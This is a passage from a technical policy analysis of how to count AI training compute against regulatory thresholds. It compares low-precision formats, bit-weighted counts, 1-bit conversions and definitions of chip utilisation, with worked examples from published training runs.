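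The evidence on 4-bit training is newer and more mixed. In 2025 NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and compared it with an 8-bit version. The gap in loss stayed below 1 per cent for most of the run and widened to slightly above 1.5 per cent near the end. Most test scores barely differed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 per cent and the 8-bit model 62.62 per cent. The 4-bit model did worse on coding, averaging 56.7 against 59.5, a difference NVIDIA suspects is due to noise in the tests.

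A year later, NVIDIA was using the format for its main models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 12 billion active parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a larger one, with 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, the larger model's training run took 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about two-thirds of the EU threshold. How to count low-precision operations is therefore already a practical question for regulators.

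NVIDIA copied the larger model at three points in its 4-bit training, rather than training a complete 16-bit version for comparison. It continued each copy in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses with those of the 4-bit model. The average gap was below 0.4 per cent. This is a weaker test than DeepSeek's because the 16-bit copies inherited any harm 4-bit training had already done, although NVIDIA says switching to 16 bits recovers most of the lost quality. The gap almost disappeared in the latest copy, but only because both versions had begun to diverge, so that result is not evidence that 4 bits are as good as 16.

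The best source for full comparisons is *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (October 2026), in which Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined the best features of several 4-bit methods and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, finished less than 0.81 per cent above its 16-bit counterpart, and a dense model with 8 billion parameters finished less than 1.2 per cent above its counterpart. Both kept the last 15 per cent of the network in 16 bits. When the researchers put all of the dense model into 4 bits, training diverged after 300 billion tokens.

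Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of 4-bit methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better early on. This is a reason for caution about *Full-Stack FP4* (2026), which put the optimiser and attention into 4 bits as well. Its 3-billion-parameter model came within 0.84 per cent of the 16-bit loss, but trained on only 64 billion tokens.

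The last column of the table shows how much extra compute would close each gap. The lower figure uses Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, and the higher one uses NVIDIA's rate of 36 per cent more compute per percentage point of the gap.

| Format | Model | Tokens | Excess loss | Compared with | Compute to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | DeepSeek, 16 and 230 billion parameters | About 1 trillion | Under 0.25% | 16-bit runs | 5–8% |
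| 4-bit | NVIDIA, 12 billion | 10 trillion | Just over 1.5% | 8-bit run | 35–59% |
| 4-bit | NVIDIA, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% | Short 16-bit continuations | 8–13% |
| 4-bit | Mixture of experts, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% | 16-bit run | 18–28% |
| 4-bit | Dense, 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% | 16-bit run | 27–45% |
| 4-bit, with optimiser and attention | 3 billion | 64 billion | 0.84% | 16-bit run | 18–29% |

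On these figures, an operation in a 4-bit run is worth about 63 to 92 per cent of one at higher precision. The conversion is rough, and part of each network stayed at 16 bits, so the 4-bit operations may be worth slightly less than this. Counting operations equally at every precision therefore overstates what a 4-bit run achieves, in the worst case by more than the Commission's margin. But counting each 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one would be much less accurate.

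It is less clear what happens in larger runs. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) fitted a trend to small mixture-of-experts models and found that the gap between 4 and 16 bits narrowed as compute increased but did not disappear. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) trained 375 small models and concluded that part of the error remains even with more data or a larger model. These findings are compatible, because a gap can narrow for a long time and still level off above zero.

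A permanent error would matter more in larger runs, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 4-bit training runs three times as fast as 16-bit, using 8 bits throughout the network becomes the better choice for runs above roughly 5 × 10²² operations. NVIDIA has trained in 4 bits with over a hundred times that much compute. NVIDIA sells the chips, so it has an interest in showing that the format works, but the prediction by Kim and colleagues also extrapolates far beyond their largest runs, which took only about 2 × 10²⁰ operations.

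### The 2024 formula and what replaced it

An influential attempt to relate bits to quality came from Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*. They trained 465 language models with numbers of 3 to 16 bits and started from the usual scaling law:

**loss = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E**

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the results, and *E* is the loss that no amount of training removes. Kumar and colleagues proposed that shorter numbers have the same effect as a smaller model, and so replaced *N* with an effective number of parameters:

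**effective N = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³**

*P* is the number of bits, and the fitted constant *γ* measures how sensitive the model is to low precision. The expression is cubed because the researchers lowered the precision of three things together: the parameters, the values passed between layers and the values stored for attention.

If *γ* is 4, for example, a model's effective parameters are 95 per cent of its actual parameters when it is trained in 16 bits, 65 per cent in 8 bits and 25 per cent in 4 bits. If the compute used by an operation is proportional to its bits, moving from 16 bits to 8 is a good trade, because it halves the compute and loses only about a third of the effective parameters. Moving from 8 to 4 halves the compute again but loses about 60 per cent of the remaining effective parameters, so it is not worthwhile. Consistent with this, Kumar and colleagues found that the best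 precision was 7 to 8 bits, whatever the compute budget.

Equal counting would be hard to defend if 8-bit training really had the effect of removing a third of a model, but these experiments were small. The formula was fitted to models with at most 220 million parameters and checked on models with up to 1.7 billion. The researchers also used integers and reduced precision only in the forward pass, leaving the backward pass, which has two-thirds of the operations, unchanged. They described their results as "suggestive rather than prescriptive".

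Later work has changed most of the conclusions. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that real floating-point runs deviated significantly from the formula. It proposes a replacement that accounts for how a format divides its bits between range and precision, and how many values share a scale factor. *QuEST* (2025) introduced a better training method and found the best trade-off at around 4 bits. Kim and colleagues calculate that the best precision rises with the compute budget, whereas Kumar and colleagues held that it does not depend on the budget.

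The size of the penalty evidently depends on the training method as well as the number of bits. If a regulator had written the 2024 constants into a reporting rule, the rule would have discounted 8-bit operations for a weakness that engineers had largely removed by the end of that year.

### Weighting each operation by its bits

The main rival to the raw count multiplies each operation by its share of 16 bits:

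**bit-weighted count = (P ÷ 16) × 6 × parameters × tokens**

Kumar and colleagues use this formula to express a training budget, and the US export-control rating for chips, Total Processing Performance, also depends on bit length. In the example run, version A uses 16-bit numbers, so its total stays at 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The total for version B, which uses 8-bit numbers, falls to 4.5 × 10²⁴, and a 4-bit version would total 2.25 × 10²⁴.

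There are reasonable arguments for weighting operations by precision. A 16-bit operation occupies more of the chip for longer than a lower-precision one, so a weighted count should be closer to what the developer paid. It also uses more electricity and processes more bits of information. Even the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the workload may differ with precision.

None of these quantities is proportional to the number of bits. According to NVIDIA's figures, its recent chips process 6-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. Its GB200 chip processes 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones, in line with the formula, but the GB300 processes them six times as fast. Developers also don't get the full advertised speedup. Version B of the example run needs two-thirds of version A's chip-hours, so a count proportional to chip-hours would put version B at 6 × 10²⁴.

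Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by dividing the operations by the speed-up each format achieves instead of by its length. They call the result BF16-equivalent FLOPs. This unit is sensible for planning a budget, but as a legal measure it would change with every new chip and software improvement.

Energy use does not follow the formula either. *BitNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) estimates that one 16-bit multiplication and one 16-bit addition together use 0.50 picojoules on a chip with 7-nanometre circuits. The same pair in 8-bit integers uses 0.077 picojoules, so halving the bits cuts the energy by about 85 per cent.

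A weighting rule would also have to specify which bits to count. In an 8-bit run, the multiplications take 8-bit inputs, but the additions ideally happen at 32 bits. Taken literally, the formula gives an 8-bit multiplication a weight of 0.5 and the addition that follows it a weight of 2. In a 16-bit run, the weights are 1 and 2. Version A would then have a count of 1.35 × 10²⁵ and version B a count of 1.13 × 10²⁵. Both would be above the EU threshold, and B's count would be one-sixth lower than A's instead of half. Supporters of weighting presumably mean the format of the inputs.

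The more serious objection is that weighting rewards developers for switching to a lower-precision format. A developer planning a 16-bit run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations could switch to 8 bits and report 7.5 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold. The model would be nearly as good and cheaper to train. The savings in chip time would be reason enough to switch, though few developers would do so just to avoid regulation.

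A bit-weighted threshold would loosen as the industry moved to shorter numbers, even if no one decided to change it. A limit of 10²⁵ would allow 2 × 10²⁵ operations at 8 bits or 4 × 10²⁵ at 4 bits. The pace would depend on how fast developers adopt new formats. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) covers notable models released since 2008. Both of the common 16-bit formats reached half of new models after about three years and became the default within five. Based on that pattern, Epoch AI expected 8-bit training to be standard by around 2028, with 4-bit training perhaps following later.

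That forecast, from May 2025, may be too slow for the models that matter to regulators. Epoch AI could identify the format for only 272 of 837 models, and many recent high-profile developers disclose too little to be included. It also found that early adopters tend to be among the largest training runs of their year. NVIDIA released its 4-bit models two years before 8-bit training was forecast to become standard.

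Weighting operations by bit width would loosen a compute threshold only modestly. Going from 16 bits to 4 would quadruple the permitted number of operations, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold every year. The threshold would still be useful, but weighting would exempt some models, mainly those close to the threshold, for a reason that has little to do with their capabilities.

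A lawmaker who wants to exempt cheap projects could also set a cost condition directly, as New York's legislature did at first. That would at least make the law's purpose clear. A bit-weighted count measures cost poorly, and it measures capability even less well.

### The conversion for 1-bit models

Erben and colleagues generally treat precision as irrelevant to the count, but make an exception for 1-bit models such as BitNet. They recommend counting the operations the model actually performs instead of the full-precision equivalent. They suggest in a footnote replacing the usual 6 × parameters × tokens with 0.16 × parameters × tokens.

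The coefficient of 0.16 comes from energy estimates by Wang and colleagues for a 30-billion-parameter model on a 7-nanometre chip. With 16-bit numbers, the estimates are 5.21 for multiplications and 2.45 for additions, or 7.66 in total. For BitNet, they are 0.06 and 0.14, or 0.20 in total. The ratio of the two totals is 38.3, and dividing 6 by 38.3 gives 0.16.

For a 1-bit version of the example run, the result is dramatic:

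**0.16 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²³ operations**

The conventional count is 9 × 10²⁴. Under this formula, a 1-bit model could use 3.7 × 10²⁶ conventional operations before reaching the EU threshold.

The study recommends counting operations, but the conversion counts energy and labels the result as operations. By the equations that Wang and colleagues give for a matrix multiplication, 1-bit parameters cut the number of operations by about half, not by a factor of 38. Most of the energy saving comes from replacing 16-bit arithmetic with 8-bit integer additions, which use much less energy each. Erben and colleagues disregard such differences for every other format.

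If energy were the right basis for counting operations, it would have to apply to those formats too. The same estimates put a 30-billion-parameter model at 25.92 in 32-bit form, 3.4 times the 16-bit figure. A 32-bit operation should then count as more than three 16-bit operations, even though, according to the study, the two formats produce almost equally capable models.

The estimates also describe a finished model in use. They give the energy for one forward pass over 512 tokens, and the footnote refers to BitNet's inference requirements. (The footnote gives the figures in picojoules per operation, but they are joules for a whole model. The ratio is the same.) Training is different because Wang and colleagues keep the gradients and a copy of the parameters in high precision. If the 38.3-fold saving applied only to the forward pass, the coefficient would be 2 ÷ 38.3 + 4, or about 4.05. The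 example run would then count as 6.1 × 10²⁴, about 25 times the footnote's figure.

Even if the method is accepted, the coefficient changes with the model and chip used for the estimates. Using the estimates for a model of 6.7 billion parameters gives 0.21 instead of 0.16, and also using those for an older 45-nanometre chip gives 0.25. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) describes a successor to BitNet whose parameters can be −1, 0 or +1, and reports an energy saving of 71.4 times. The same method would give that model a coefficient of 0.084, about half of BitNet's, even though each of its parameters carries more information.

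Wang and colleagues wanted to compare the running costs of finished models. They point out that the usual count of floating-point operations does not suit a model whose running cost comes mostly from integer arithmetic, and they are right if the aim is to estimate an electricity bill.

When a threshold stands in for capability, the relevant evidence is how well 1-bit models perform. This evidence is more limited than the evidence for 8 or 4 bits. Wang and colleagues trained 1-bit models of up to 30 billion parameters and found that the performance gap with 16-bit models narrowed as model size increased. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2-billion-parameter model that used the three-valued parameters, was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and performed on a par with leading open models of similar size. Other developers had trained those models on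 different data, so this comparison is much less controlled than DeepSeek's. The training run used about 4.8 × 10²² conventional operations, or about 1/200 of the EU threshold.

If 1-bit models keep up with 16-bit models of the same size at larger scales, then 6 × parameters × tokens is the better guide to their capabilities, and a coefficient of 0.16 would leave out most of that compute. If they fall behind, some discount would be fair, but its size would have to be based on comparisons of the models' performance rather than on energy estimates.

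### Hard cases

Integer arithmetic is the easiest of the difficult cases to settle on the merits, though whether the EU's definition covers it is a legal question. Kumar and colleagues found that the formula they had fitted to integer runs also predicted floating-point runs well until precision fell to 4 bits, where floating-point numbers did noticeably better. An 8-bit integer operation and an 8-bit floating-point operation are therefore close substitutes, and a rule that counted only one of them would encourage developers to use the other.

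A finished model's labeled precision can also differ from the precision of the arithmetic used to train it. Some developers reduce the precision of only the parameters during training, so that the model adapts, and still do every multiplication in 16 bits. Kumar and colleagues note that this saves no compute, because current chips need both inputs to a matrix multiplication to be in the same format. A developer could truthfully call the result a 4-bit model even though its training used no 4-bit multiplications. The same is true of many 1-bit models. Sign flips can replace their multiplications, but this saves compute only on chips with circuits made for it. The label makes no difference if all operations count equally, but a rule that weights operations by bit width would need to specify that it means the width used in the arithmetic, not the width of the stored parameters.

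Some methods avoid multiplication. *Ultra-low Precision Multiplication-free Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) rounds numbers to powers of two, which can be multiplied by adding their exponents, as in 4 × 8 = 2² × 2³ = 2⁵. Each multiplication becomes a 4-bit integer addition and a logical operation (XOR) that determines the sign. The researchers tested this on ResNet50, an image-recognition model, and estimated that it cuts the energy of a multiply-accumulate by about 96.6 per cent.

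Counting the operations the chip now performs gives a perverse result. The integer addition, the XOR and the addition to the running total make three operations where there used to be two, so the coefficient rises from 6 to 9 and the example run goes from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.35 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold. An energy-based conversion instead reduces the coefficient to 3.4 per cent of 6, or about 0.2, which puts the same run at 3 × 10²³, lower than the operation count by a factor of 45.

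The simplest solution is to count mathematical steps regardless of how the chip carries them out, as the defunct US export rule did. The coefficient then stays at six whether the hardware multiplies, adds exponents or flips signs. This convention will sometimes count arithmetic that no machine performed. But the reported number stays the same when only the circuits change, and a developer can calculate it before choosing a chip.

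Changing formats during a run does not affect the total under equal counting, but under any other system the developer must weight each phase separately, which is tedious. NVIDIA suggests training mostly in 4 bits and switching to 16 near the end, which recovers much of the lost quality. Suppose the developer of the example run switched to 16 bits for the last fifth of the tokens and kept 15 per cent of the network in 16 bits throughout. The average weight would be 0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15, or 0.3625, in the 4-bit phase and 0.8 × 0.3625 + 0.2, or 0.49, over the whole run. This gives a bit-weighted count of 4.4 × 10²⁴.

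To check that figure, an official would need to know the format used by every layer in every phase. Erben and colleagues mention methods that switch between full precision and shorter formats within a single run, which would require an even longer record. If operations count equally at every precision, an estimate based on parameters and tokens doesn't require this information, but one based on chip-hours still does.

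## Utilisation and why the same run takes different chip-hours

To convert chip-hours into operations, a developer needs the run's utilisation, the share of peak throughput it achieved. A cloud invoice gives the chip-hours and a specification sheet gives the peak, but utilisation comes only from the developer's own records. It is also the least certain of the three numbers, partly because engineers use the word for three different quantities.

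### What "utilisation" can mean

Busy time is the share of time a chip spends running any program. NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool reports this figure as "GPU utilisation". A chip that spends a whole second passing data to its neighbours is 100 per cent busy, even if it does almost no arithmetic.

Hardware utilisation is the number of operations of any kind that a chip performs per second, divided by its peak throughput in a specified number format.

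Model utilisation, which engineers usually call model FLOPs utilisation or MFU, has the same denominator but counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. It is lower than hardware utilisation mainly because of recomputation. In the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate values that the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. If the chips recalculate everything, they run the forward pass twice and perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six.

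Version A of the example run has a model utilisation of 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak. Suppose that its developer recomputes every intermediate value and that the chips are busy 95 per cent of the time. The count for its 6.25 million chip-hours then depends on which figure goes into the formula:

| Figure used as utilisation | Value | Resulting count |
|---|---|---|
| Model utilisation | 40% | 9 × 10²⁴ |
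| Hardware utilisation | 53% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Busy time | 95% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The estimate for the run stays below the EU threshold only if it is calculated with model utilisation. The European Commission asks providers for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" but doesn't define it. The Commission also says providers need not count recomputation, which implies model utilisation, and Erben and colleagues use that measure in their version of the formula. But a provider that looks up "GPU utilisation" in its monitoring software will find busy time instead.

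### What keeps chips below their peak

Busy time falls when chips have nothing to run, usually because something has broken or their input has not arrived. Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. Even frequent failures can have little effect on utilisation. During the training of Llama 3, chips failed about every three hours, which reduced model utilisation by an estimated 1 per cent.

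The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model utilisation of 21 per cent for pretraining during steady running, and 18 per cent when the slow steps after each restart are included. A developer who applied the steady figure to all its chip-hours would overstate its compute by about 17 per cent, which is more than half of the error the Commission allows. The Commission asks for an average over the whole duration of use, so 18 per cent is the better figure. This figure still covers only the steps the chips executed, and including any time the cluster spent idle would reduce it further.

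Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, adds another kind of waiting. The chips that update the model need finished attempts, so they may have to wait while other chips generate them.

A chip can also be busy without getting near its peak speed. Epoch AI's guide explains that many calculations are limited by memory speed, which has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Splitting a model over many chips adds traffic between them, and matrices of an awkward size leave parts of each chip unused. The guide describes utilisation above 75 per cent as very unlikely, even on a single chip.

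Communication is a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models, because the software must send each token to whichever chips hold the parts of the model it needs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts that model's ratio of computation to communication at roughly one to one, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle about half the time if the chips did one after the other. DeepSeek therefore wrote software that sends one batch of text between chips while they work on another. This avoids most of the delay, but according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, communication still tied up as many as 20 of the processing blocks on each chip, which could otherwise have done arithmetic.

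Recomputation also lowers model utilisation, because it fills chip time with operations that don't count. DeepSeek recomputed only a few steps, each needing little compute. Huawei's *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes a model that needed less memory than a larger model in the same family, so the developers could stop most of the recomputation and train faster. A larger share of the chips' operations then counted, though the chips may have performed no more operations per second than before.

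### How long sequences change the figure

Attention takes more operations per token as the text gets longer. Developers disagree about how many of these operations to count, so they can report different utilisation for identical runs.

Some calculations leave out attention. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses the rule of six alone, and says attention would have added only about 2 per cent because the software did not compare tokens from different documents. With long texts, leaving out attention makes utilisation look lower than it is, because the chips spend time on operations that are not counted.

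Other papers include attention but differ on how much of it the model needs. Attention compares tokens with one another, and the comparisons form a square table with a row and a column for each token. A language model can use only earlier tokens, so nearly half of the table is irrelevant and good software skips it. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training with Huawei chips, counts only the relevant half. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) counts the whole table, following the formula Google used for its PaLM model.

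DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives two model utilisation figures for the same run, 38.94 per cent when counting the relevant half of the table and 43.73 per cent when counting the whole table. The chip speed was the same, but any estimate based on the second figure is 12 per cent higher.

Counting half or all of the attention table can determine whether a run near a threshold exceeds it. With contexts of 8,192 tokens and a width of 10,240, the example run comes to 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations if the developer counts half of the table, and 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above the EU threshold, if they count all of it. The Commission's guidelines don't specify which version to use. Counting half seems right, because the rest contributes nothing to the model, but a provider would have a hard time showing that from the text of the guidelines.

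The choice has a larger effect on small models. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which counts the operations in each part of a model separately, found that attention accounted for 26.5 per cent of operations in a model with 130 million parameters and 18.8 per cent in one with 500 million, both trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The smaller model ran on Huawei's Ascend chips and the larger on NVIDIA's H100, but the difference in attention's share comes from the models' shapes. Anyone comparing the two chips using the rule of six would wrongly attribute part of that difference to the hardware.

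### DeepSeek-V3 on both sides of the threshold

DeepSeek has published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to calculate its training compute in several ways. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six gives

**6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations**

DeepSeek's own figure of about 250 billion operations per token includes attention. Multiplying it by the number of tokens gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Either way, the model is well below the EU threshold.

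The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final stages, for a total of 2.788 million. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA adapted to US export rules. An H800's peak is 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about 1,980 trillion with the 8-bit numbers that the run mostly used.

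The table converts the total chip-hours at different levels of utilisation:

| Utilisation | With the 16-bit peak | With the 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 50%, as in the Commission's examples | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 38.94%, as DeepSeek measured | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 30%, Epoch AI's default | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |

An official who knew only the chip-hours could use the chips' peak speed to calculate an upper limit on the compute, because no chip can exceed its peak. These chips were doing 8-bit arithmetic, so the 8-bit peak is the right one to use. It gives twice the threshold, which leaves open whether the model is below it. The 16-bit peak in the first row gives just under 10²⁵, but this doesn't prove that the model is below the threshold, because chips doing 8-bit arithmetic can exceed their 16-bit peak.

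DeepSeek measured its 38.94 per cent utilisation against the 16-bit peak, although the run was mostly in 8 bits. This is a common way to report utilisation because it makes runs in different formats easy to compare, but the figure is easy to misread. Someone who knows that the run used 8-bit numbers might multiply by the 8-bit peak and get 7.7 × 10²⁴, about twice the real figure. Utilisation against the 8-bit peak was only 19.5 per cent.

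For pretraining alone, the two methods agree almost exactly. At full 16-bit speed, 2.664 million chip-hours would give 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and 3.7 × 10²⁴ is 39 per cent of that. This is not an independent check, because DeepSeek's published speed of 385 trillion operations per second was calculated by multiplying each chip's tokens per second by the same 250 billion operations per token.

### Which peak to use when a run mixes formats

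The format of the large matrix multiplications usually determines which peak to use. The exception is when jobs in different formats share a chip, for instance when it trains one model in 16 bits while running another in 8 bits. Monitoring tools cannot separate the two jobs, so Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak of the smallest format. They accept that this may overestimate the compute, which they consider safer than underestimating it.

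The rule works only if the utilisation figure is measured against the same peak. Applying it to DeepSeek's published 38.94 per cent would double the count. A developer that has measured its utilisation against a stated peak should use that peak and doesn't need the rule.

With an assumed utilisation, the overestimate can be large, especially for 4-bit training. On NVIDIA's GB300, 4-bit operations run six times as fast as 16-bit ones. If 85 per cent of a run's operations are in 4 bits and the rest in 16, even a perfectly efficient chip averages only

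**1 ÷ (0.85 ÷ 6 + 0.15) = 3.4 times its 16-bit peak**

The smallest-format rule instead sets the peak at six times, about 75 per cent higher than the chip could reach on this mixture. The slow operations take more than half the time, although they are a small part of the work.

### The Commission's assumption of 50 per cent

The two worked examples based on chip-hours in the European Commission's guidelines both assume 50 per cent utilisation. The Commission does not explain this figure, which is optimistic but within Erben and colleagues' normal range. Epoch AI's default is 30 per cent for large language models and 40 per cent for other networks.

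One of the examples, an image generator with a billion parameters, took 200,000 chip-hours to train on A100s. At full speed, that would be 2.16 × 10²³ operations. At 50 per cent utilisation it is 1.08 × 10²³, which the Commission rounds to 10²³. At Epoch AI's 40 per cent it would be 8.6 × 10²², and at 30 per cent 6.5 × 10²².

This matters because 10²³ is also the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. The image generator passes it only if its utilisation was above 46 per cent. The Commission used this example and seven others to choose the threshold. Six of the eight compute estimates are based on model size and data, so assuming a lower utilisation might not have changed its decision, but it would have made this model look like a reason for a slightly lower threshold.

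The other example, the language model that took 370,000 H100-hours, is odder. By the rule of six, a model with its one billion parameters would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach the Commission's estimate of 6.5 × 10²³ operations. That is three times as many tokens as any other language model in the Commission's list. If it had trained on 36 trillion tokens, the next-highest number in the list, it would have used 2.2 × 10²³ operations, and utilisation would have been about 16 per cent. The model may have had an unusual training method that the rule doesn't account for. More likely, its chips were much less efficient than the Commission assumed.

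Under the guidelines, providers that use more than one type of chip in a run should average the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type, and multiply by the average utilisation. This slightly underestimates compute when the faster chips also have higher utilisation. Suppose a developer uses equal numbers of the chips in versions A and C of the example run, which have peaks of 1,000 and 400 trillion operations per second and reach 400 and 100 trillion. The true average speed is 250 trillion. But the average peak is 700 trillion and the average utilisation is 32.5 per cent, which gives 227.5 trillion, 9 per cent too low. Calculating the total for each type separately and adding the results avoids this error.

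### Is 85 per cent plausible?

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) applies the EU formula in unusual detail. The information company Thomson Reuters and its partners built the Thomson family of models by further training Alibaba's open Qwen models. The researchers measured utilisation at each stage of training the small model, then used the same percentages to estimate the compute for the large one.

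All the chips were NVIDIA B200s, each with a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second. The researchers used utilisation rates of 85 per cent for continued pretraining on legal, tax and news documents, 66 per cent for training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 35 and 56 per cent for two stages of reinforcement learning. The large model's total was 4.6 × 10²³ operations, about 2.2 times the total at a uniform 30 per cent. They describe 30 per cent as conservative, but for a legal threshold it is the less cautious choice because it produces a lower count.

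The 85 per cent is far above the published range for language models, and the other details of the same stage make it hard to believe as a share of peak. The large model uses 17 billion parameters per token, and the researchers set a budget of 200 billion tokens. The rule of six gives

**6 × (17 × 10⁹) × (200 × 10⁹) = 2.0 × 10²² operations**

Chen and colleagues report 2.5 × 10²³ operations for this stage, about twelve times as many as the training required. The stage ran on 128 chips for just under twelve days, long enough for 2.9 × 10²³ operations at full speed, so the training required only about 7 per cent of what the chips could have done. Attention cannot explain the gap, because the sequences were only 8,192 tokens long. Recomputation cannot explain it either, because it would raise the figure to about 9 per cent at most.

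So the 85 per cent is probably busy time. By comparison, the *Beam Model Technical Report* uses the same 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion for NVIDIA's newer B300 and arrives at a model utilisation of 21 per cent. The Thomson researchers set out the rule of six as an independent check but give no result for it, though calculating one would have revealed the problem.

Replacing the pretraining figure with the rule-of-six count reduces the total for the large model from 4.6 × 10²³ to 2.3 × 10²³, and the figures for the other stages may be too high for the same reason. They are certainly less precise. Utilisation in the first stage of reinforcement learning was 35 per cent, plus or minus 16.5 points, because the tasks varied and the chips had to wait for scores. The stage's count varies by a factor of nearly three across that range alone.

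None of this changes the legal outcome, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, their chips could have performed only 7.1 × 10²³ operations even at full 16-bit speed, far below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. But in a run forty times larger, the same misunderstanding would place a model well above the threshold when it was actually below it.

### Chips and efficiency in different countries

Developers in different countries often train on different chips. Most published figures are for NVIDIA chips, but Google and Amazon also design their own (TPUs and Trainium), and some Chinese developers use Huawei's Ascend. A chip's peak performance is the manufacturer's claim about ideal conditions, while utilisation is measured and depends on the model, the software and the network as much as on the chip.

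| Chip | 16-bit peak, TFLOP/s | Published utilisation of that peak | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H800, made for export to China | 989 | 39% (44% with the whole attention table) | DeepSeek-V3 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2,250 | 21% (18% with restarts) | Beam |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2,250 | 85%, probably busy time; about 7% by the rule of six | Thomson, continued pretraining |
| Huawei Ascend, in the Atlas 900 A3 system | About 353, probably for 16 bits | Depends on the experiment and its method of counting | *HyperParallel-FSDP* experiments |

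The H800 shows why a chip's peak speed is a poor guide to the effect of an export restriction. Its 16-bit peak matches the H100's, but to satisfy US rules, NVIDIA cut the speed of the links between chips in the same machine from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, as *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes. The H800 is therefore more likely to sit idle waiting for data. DeepSeek avoided a common way of splitting a model that relies on fast links, and limited how many machines each token could visit. It reached a respectable 39 per cent utilisation, but had to design both the model and the software around the chip to do so. A developer with less skilled engineers could have used many more chip-hours for the same training run.

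Reliable numbers for Huawei's chips are harder to find. *HyperParallel-FSDP* derives the peak of about 353 trillion operations per second from training logs, by dividing the reported speed by the reported utilisation, rather than taking it from a specification sheet. The result is the peak that the software assumed, which a chip may not be able to reach. The paper's utilisation figures are also not all comparable with one another, because one experiment repeats the values in its log while another uses a common method.

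If 353 trillion is right, the chip's peak is a little over a third of the H100's. At 30 per cent utilisation, the example run would need about 24 million chip-hours, close to version C's 25 million and nearly four times as many as version A.

Ascend chips have a lot of arithmetic power relative to the speed of their memory and links, so their peak is hard to reach. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) explains that Huawei chose a wider model partly because wide layers give the chips more arithmetic to do for each piece of data they fetch. Huawei relied on simulations of how fast different designs would run to make this choice. For the smaller Pangu Pro model, Huawei reports that better software and settings raised model utilisation by 35 per cent in relative terms, so the same training would need about a quarter fewer chip-hours on the same chips.

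The best published utilisation figures for Google come from the early 2020s. Epoch AI's guide gives 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA language model. Around the same time, researchers elsewhere reported 43 to 52 per cent for large models on NVIDIA hardware. These figures are too old to be a good guide to today's chips, and Google had reason to publish its successes.

The evidence doesn't support assigning each country a typical utilisation. DeepSeek's Chinese run on a restricted chip achieved nearly twice the utilisation of Beam's run on a much newer one. Part of this difference may come from the chips, because arithmetic speed improves faster than memory speed, which makes the peak of each new generation harder to reach. The rest depends on choices that vary between companies, and there are too few published runs to separate the causes.

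### Who would gain or lose from a default

A regulator could avoid arguments about utilisation by setting a default, so that every developer multiplied its chip-hours by the same percentage of peak. Applied to the example run, two plausible defaults give these results:

| Version | Actual utilisation | Count with a 30% default | Count with a 50% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 16-bit on fast chips | 40% | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.13 × 10²⁵ |
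| B, 8-bit on fast chips | 30% | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| C, 16-bit on slow chips | 25% | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |

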